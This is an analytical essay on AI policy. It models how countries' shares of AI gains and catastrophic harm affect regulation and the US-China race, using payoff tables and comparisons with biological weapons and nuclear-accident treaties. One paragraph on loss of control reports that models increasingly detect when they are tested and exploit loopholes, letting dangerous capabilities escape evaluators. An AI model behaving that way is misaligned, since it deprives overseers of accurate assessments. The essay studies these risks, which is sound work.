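The domestic share of the harm is easiest to calculate for human extinction, in which Americans would make up 4.2 per cent of the dead. But extinction is also the danger with the weakest evidence, and nobody knows how likely it is. Investigators have documented many cyberattacks, but the share of the harm falling on any one country varies enormously.

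Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Lashkari warned that people judge probabilities poorly and that a question's wording can affect the answer. He also quoted the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, who complained that many of the questions were written from the perspective of people worried about extinction. Jones's calculation does not depend on estimates that high. He told Gilson in 2026 that even a 1 per cent probability would justify economically large precautions.

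Tests provide more direct evidence of what AI can do, but they do not measure the probability of a catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues report that one OpenAI model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at troubleshooting virology procedures. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. By the end of that year, studies of how much AI helps people in practice had given mixed results. One found that AI helped substantially with harmless substitute tasks. Earlier studies had found little or no help, but they used small samples and weaker models.

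Loss of control is harder to test. Bengio and colleagues judged that the systems they assessed lacked the capabilities needed for it but were improving in relevant ones, such as working autonomously. More models could also detect when they were being tested and exploit loopholes, so evaluators might miss a dangerous capability. A scientific panel set up by the UN (2026) warned in July that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

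Tran regards the probability and severity of AI risks as indeterminate. If that is right, a government cannot strictly give the harm its full weight, because it cannot calculate its expected size. It must still decide what to do. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma" because acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed.

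Governments have often tightened oversight of laboratories after accidents at home. Most of those accidents harmed few people, so officials had time to learn from them. Smaller AI failures could provide similar warnings, but if the first unmistakable evidence of loss of control were the catastrophe itself, no government could tighten its rules afterwards.

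## How concentrated gains and rivalry change the AI case

If a country receives a share b of a project's worldwide gains and bears a share h of its worldwide harm, a self-interested government there will approve the project when the harm is up to b/h times the gains. The two shares may be close for published pathogen research, but frontier AI is a commercial product, and most of the companies that earn money from it are American.

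### Who gains from frontier AI

According to the writer Benjamin Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic, both based in San Francisco, had combined revenue running at $100 billion a year by July 2026. Stanford University's AI Index found that private investors put $109 billion into American AI companies in 2024, nearly 12 times as much as into Chinese ones. It counted 40 notable models from the United States that year, 15 from China and three from Europe.

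Revenue is a poor measure of b, because customers usually get more from a product than they pay for it. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American companies had kept only about 2 per cent of the value of their innovations since the Second World War, and that consumers had received most of the rest. AI could follow the same pattern. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) cites estimates that AI could be worth $17 trillion or more a year to the world economy. The revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic is less than 1 per cent of that, and most ChatGPT users live outside the United States.

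Chinese developers give away much of the value of their models by publishing the weights. Asia Times (2026) reports that China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South. Both practices spread the gains abroad, although China keeps any influence it wins in return.

The size of b therefore depends on how much of the value developers keep. Suppose for simplicity that every leading developer is American and that users' gains are proportional to national income, so that 25 per cent go to the United States and 17 per cent to the European Union. If a catastrophe's harm is also valued in proportion to income, h is 25 per cent for the United States and 17 per cent for the EU.

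| Share of the gains that developers keep | b, United States | b/h, United States | b, EU | b/h, EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 26.5% | 1.06 | 16.7% | 0.98 |
| 20% | 40% | 1.6 | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| 50% | 62.5% | 2.5 | 8.5% | 0.5 |

If developers keep as little of the gains as Nordhaus estimated, a purely self-interested American government would judge AI almost as the world would. If developers keep half, the government would accept harm of up to two and a half times the gains.

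The ratios are much higher if every life counts equally. For a catastrophe that killed everyone, h would then be 4.2 per cent for the United States and about 5.5 per cent for the EU, while most of the gains would still go to people with high incomes. If developers kept 20 per cent, b/h would be about 9.5 for the United States and 2.5 for the EU. On these figures, wealth does more than ownership of the companies to make the American government too lenient, and it would make European governments lenient as well.

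### Europe and the United States

The model predicts stricter rules in the EU than in the United States, because Europeans are exposed to the same dangers but own few of the leading developers. The EU's AI Act of 2024, which Abraham and colleagues describe as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI, fits the prediction. Since August 2025 it has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm and to report serious incidents. The European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026.

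The US government has been more reluctant. According to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), President Trump said in September that he hesitated to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. A country with a high b would have the same reason to hesitate.

The EU has since relaxed its timetable. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the duties will begin in August 2028. The duties on frontier models remain in place, so the EU is still the stricter of the two on catastrophic risk. But the delay shows that strict rules can also burden a place with few leading developers. European companies that use AI would have had to comply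 before the technical standards were ready, and European governments want an AI industry of their own.

Other places fit the prediction badly. California has about 0.5 per cent of the world's people and most of the leading American developers, so its b/h should be higher than the national figure. But in 2025 it required the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, although its governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before. Japan has few leading developers, yet its 2025 AI law mainly promotes the technology and imposes no penalties.

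A broader comparison also gives the model little support. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), by a group of Chinese and foreign experts, assessed how well 24 countries had prepared for the risks of frontier AI. Fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. Since the leading developers are concentrated in two countries, most of the countries without such arrangements must be ones that the model predicts will be strict.

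Some governments may want strict rules but lack the power to impose them. A developer can leave a small market and lose little revenue, but by leaving the EU it would give up about 450 million mostly well-off customers. The EU also regulates chemicals and personal data strictly, so its AI law may result more from a general habit of regulating than from its share of the gains.

### Falling behind as a loss at home

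Rivalry adds the danger that another country will build powerful AI first, and moving faster might reduce that danger. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) examines the claim that the United States should race to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost every mental task. The claim assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. To do so, it would have to increase military power very suddenly and undermine other countries' ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. A state that puts its own survival first would regard both being at a rival's mercy and human extinction as worst cases.

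In their example, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and believes it has a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build the technology. That would lead either to loss of control or to Chinese military dominance, outcomes the United States considers equally bad. Because holding back seems twice as likely to end in disaster, the United States builds.

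The same choice looks very different from the perspective of the world as a whole. Suppose China would also have a 10 per cent chance of losing control. If the United States held back, the risk of extinction would be 2 per cent (20 per cent of 10 per cent). Building raises that risk fivefold, to 10 per cent. The United States would still build if it thought Chinese dominance was more than about 44 per cent as bad as extinction.

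A government in this position could fully count the harm at home and still choose the more dangerous course. American officials already make a similar argument about smaller dangers. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

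Katzke and Futerman reject the case for racing because they think its own assumptions imply that a race would be extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would bring military dominance, a rival might attack data centres or chip factories before it was built. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) likewise argues that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. A technology powerful enough to defeat another superpower's armed forces would also threaten the country that lost control of it.

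Even a country that won the AI race and kept control of its system might suffer at home. The few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over their fellow citizens, which could make a coup far easier. This harm would be internal to the country but external to the people in charge, who would gain power from it. They might therefore favour a race that was bad for most of the country's citizens.

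### Two versions of the race

Whether rivals can agree to slow down depends on how they compare the advantage of winning with the danger of racing. Abraham and colleagues, at the research organisation RAND, model a race between two countries to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country chooses between a normal pace and a faster one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI and receives a payoff A, while the other receives a payoff B from adopting the technology later.

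In a simplified version of this game, suppose that A is 10 and B is 2. If both countries hold back or both race, each has an even chance of winning, while a country that races alone always wins. If the winner raced, its system is more dangerous and both countries suffer an expected loss of C.

In the first version, C is only 2. Each cell gives the American payoff first and the Chinese payoff second.

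| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| **United States races** | 8, 0 | 4, 4 |

Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 8 by racing instead of 6, and if China races, the United States gets 4 by racing instead of 0. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 4, although each would get 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and neither country could rely on the other's promise to hold back without some penalty for breaking it.

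In the second version, both countries believe that racing is more dangerous, and C is 5.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 6, 6 | −3, 5 |
| **United States races** | 5, −3 | 1, 1 |

Now each country prefers mutual restraint, worth 6, even to winning a race alone, worth 5. But a country that expects its rival to race will race too, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it −3. In this trust dilemma, both countries may hold back or both may race, depending on what each expects of the other.

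One condition covers both versions. Racing improves a country's prospects by the same amount whatever its rival does, namely half the difference between A and B, which is 4 in these tables. Holding back avoids the loss C only if the rival holds back as well. If p is the probability that it will, a country does better by holding back when

p × C > (A − B)/2

When C is 2, no value of p is high enough. When C is 5, each country must be more than 80 per cent sure of the other, and when C is 20, only 20 per cent sure. Using a fuller model, Abraham and colleagues similarly find that countries tend to race when they think the first-mover advantage exceeds the risk. Cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risk is larger, though they may still race. Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that adding existential risks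 that build up over time could create conditions for cooperation.

The loss C includes only the harm each country counts. If racing would do 20 units of harm worldwide and each country would suffer a tenth of it, governments that counted only harm at home would be in the prisoner's dilemma. If they counted all 20 units, they would be in a trust dilemma and would need little confidence in each other to hold back. Ignoring harm abroad can therefore prevent an agreement altogether, as well as make one less ambitious. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2026) points out that the temptation to race grows with the number of actors when each bears a smaller share of a fixed harm.

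Fear of a rival lowers B. If coming second meant domination, B might be −10 instead of 2, and C would have to exceed 10 before any cooperation was possible. Sharing the benefits of AI raises B, because the more a country can gain by using its rival's technology, the less it loses by coming second. AI's large benefits for foreign users are therefore also a reason to expect a less intense race.

### Which version fits AI

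Katzke and Futerman believe that a race to superintelligence would be a trust dilemma. They give each country a payoff of 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, their table gives the cooperating country 2 and the racing country 0. This appears to be a slip, because a country would then do best to cooperate even if its rival raced, which contradicts their description. If the two numbers are swapped, each country should cooperate as long as it thinks there is at least a one-in-nine chance that the other will.

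They conclude that an agreement could work even if inspection were far from perfect. Their example of the United States and China is less encouraging. With a 10 per cent chance of losing control, the United States would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would not build superintelligence. If racing carried a 50 per cent chance of disaster, it would need to be only 50 per cent sure of this. Their optimism about inspection therefore depends on the total danger being very large, but they take no position on how likely loss of control is.

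Restraint also means different things in the two papers. In the RAND model, AGI arrives even if both countries hold back, so each still risks coming second. In Katzke and Futerman's analysis, mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence, so neither country has to fear the other's. A government that wanted only security would then have no reason to race alone, because racing would risk disaster and gain it nothing it valued. A government that wanted supremacy or profits might still be tempted to race.

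Such an agreement depends partly on whether inspectors could tell a superintelligence project from ordinary AI development. Katzke and Futerman think they probably could, because the project would need enormous data centres that satellites can see and would not yet be part of the civilian economy. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would make detection harder. An agreement would also be harder to reach because the companies closest to building superintelligence sell their most capable models to businesses and the public, and limiting those models would cost the countries where they are based a great deal of money. Pathogen researchers could give up an enhanced influenza virus without any comparable loss.

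Disagreement about the danger makes cooperation even harder. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes experiments in which people could pay to keep a group below a climate catastrophe threshold. When they did not know where the threshold was, their contributions collapsed, even though they understood the stakes and preferred to cooperate. Governments know even less about how much AI development would be too much.

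*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that self-interest could drive countries towards a moratorium on superintelligence. The payoff tables suggest that this could happen if governments came to see the danger as large and believed that rivals did too. In late 2026 the American government talks much more about the danger of losing its lead than about the danger of superintelligence, a view closer to the first table.

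### Biological weapons

Academic research on pathogens has never been a race of this kind. A country whose scientists come second can read the winner's paper, so A and B are nearly equal and a country gains little by taking risks to be first. Individual scientists compete for credit, but their governments have no comparable reason to fear falling behind.

State biological weapons programmes are the closest parallel to rivalry over AI. President Nixon ended the American programme in November 1969, before any treaty required it and while the Soviet programme continued. His officials thought that germ weapons added little to the security of a country with nuclear weapons, and worried that poorer countries might copy the weapons. The United States therefore preferred to hold back whatever the Soviet Union did, a preference that neither table describes.

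The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and had no inspection system, and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. Some of its scientists later said they had assumed that the Americans were cheating too. Cooperation in a trust dilemma fails when each side suspects the other in this way, although Soviet leaders may have wanted the weapons whatever the Americans did.

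Most biological weapons programmes concentrated on non-contagious microbes such as anthrax, because a contagious weapon could spread back to the country that used it. But the Soviet Union also prepared smallpox and plague as weapons. Its leaders accepted a danger to their own people for a military advantage, and a government racing towards superintelligence might do the same.

AI offers a much larger reward for coming first than germ weapons did, and it also offers civilian profits. Dasdan compares AI on eight dimensions with past efforts to control nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and judges AI less favourable to coordination on most of them. His comparison is qualitative, so it supports pessimism about an agreement but doesn't show that one is impossible.

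### Steps between the United States and China

The two governments have begun to talk about the danger they share. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). At a summit in Washington in September, they formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel to warn each other about AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts valued the new working groups as a way to keep disputes from escalating.

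Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for the two countries to guard together against AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Trump opposed global regulation that could constrain AI. Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

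Shared risk is a plausible motive for both the warning channel and the agreement on military AI. A runaway AI system or an accidental war could harm both countries, and neither measure requires a developer to slow down. Experts whom Lim and Kok (2026) interviewed for *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* saw room for cooperation on common weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite deep mistrust.

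Neither government has agreed to limit its most capable models. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Those restrictions are meant to widen the American lead, so the two governments are cooperating on accidents while competing for the lead in AI.

The warning channel would be most useful if each side trusted the other to use it. An alert could reveal what a model can do or where its safeguards are weak, so a government might prefer not to send one. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that public statements had not explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

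Rules on disease outbreaks are more definite. Mengesha points to the International Health Regulations, which require a country to notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be an international emergency. He proposes a registry in which AI developers, infrastructure operators and governments would state in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Knowing each other's plans would give them less reason to fear that nobody else would act.

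Rivals have agreed on such rules quickly after a disaster. The Soviet Union said nothing publicly about the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 until Swedish monitors detected the fallout two days later. That September, an international conference adopted a convention requiring countries to report nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours, and both superpowers signed it. The convention did not limit any country's reactors, and it came too late to help people already exposed to the fallout.

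Efforts to reach agreement among more countries have so far produced mainly proposals. The World Internet Conference report calls for comparable safety tests, checks on whether developers keep their commitments, and joint reporting of incidents. Its contributors include the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei but none of the leading American developers. It also does not cover military AI, where fear of a rival is likely to be strongest.

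Bessent said before the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. This exchange could change their incentives more than the warning channel could. If each government concluded from the other's tests that racing was more dangerous than it had thought, both would have more reason to hold back. But if the tests mainly showed how capable the other side's models were, both could have less reason to hold back. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.
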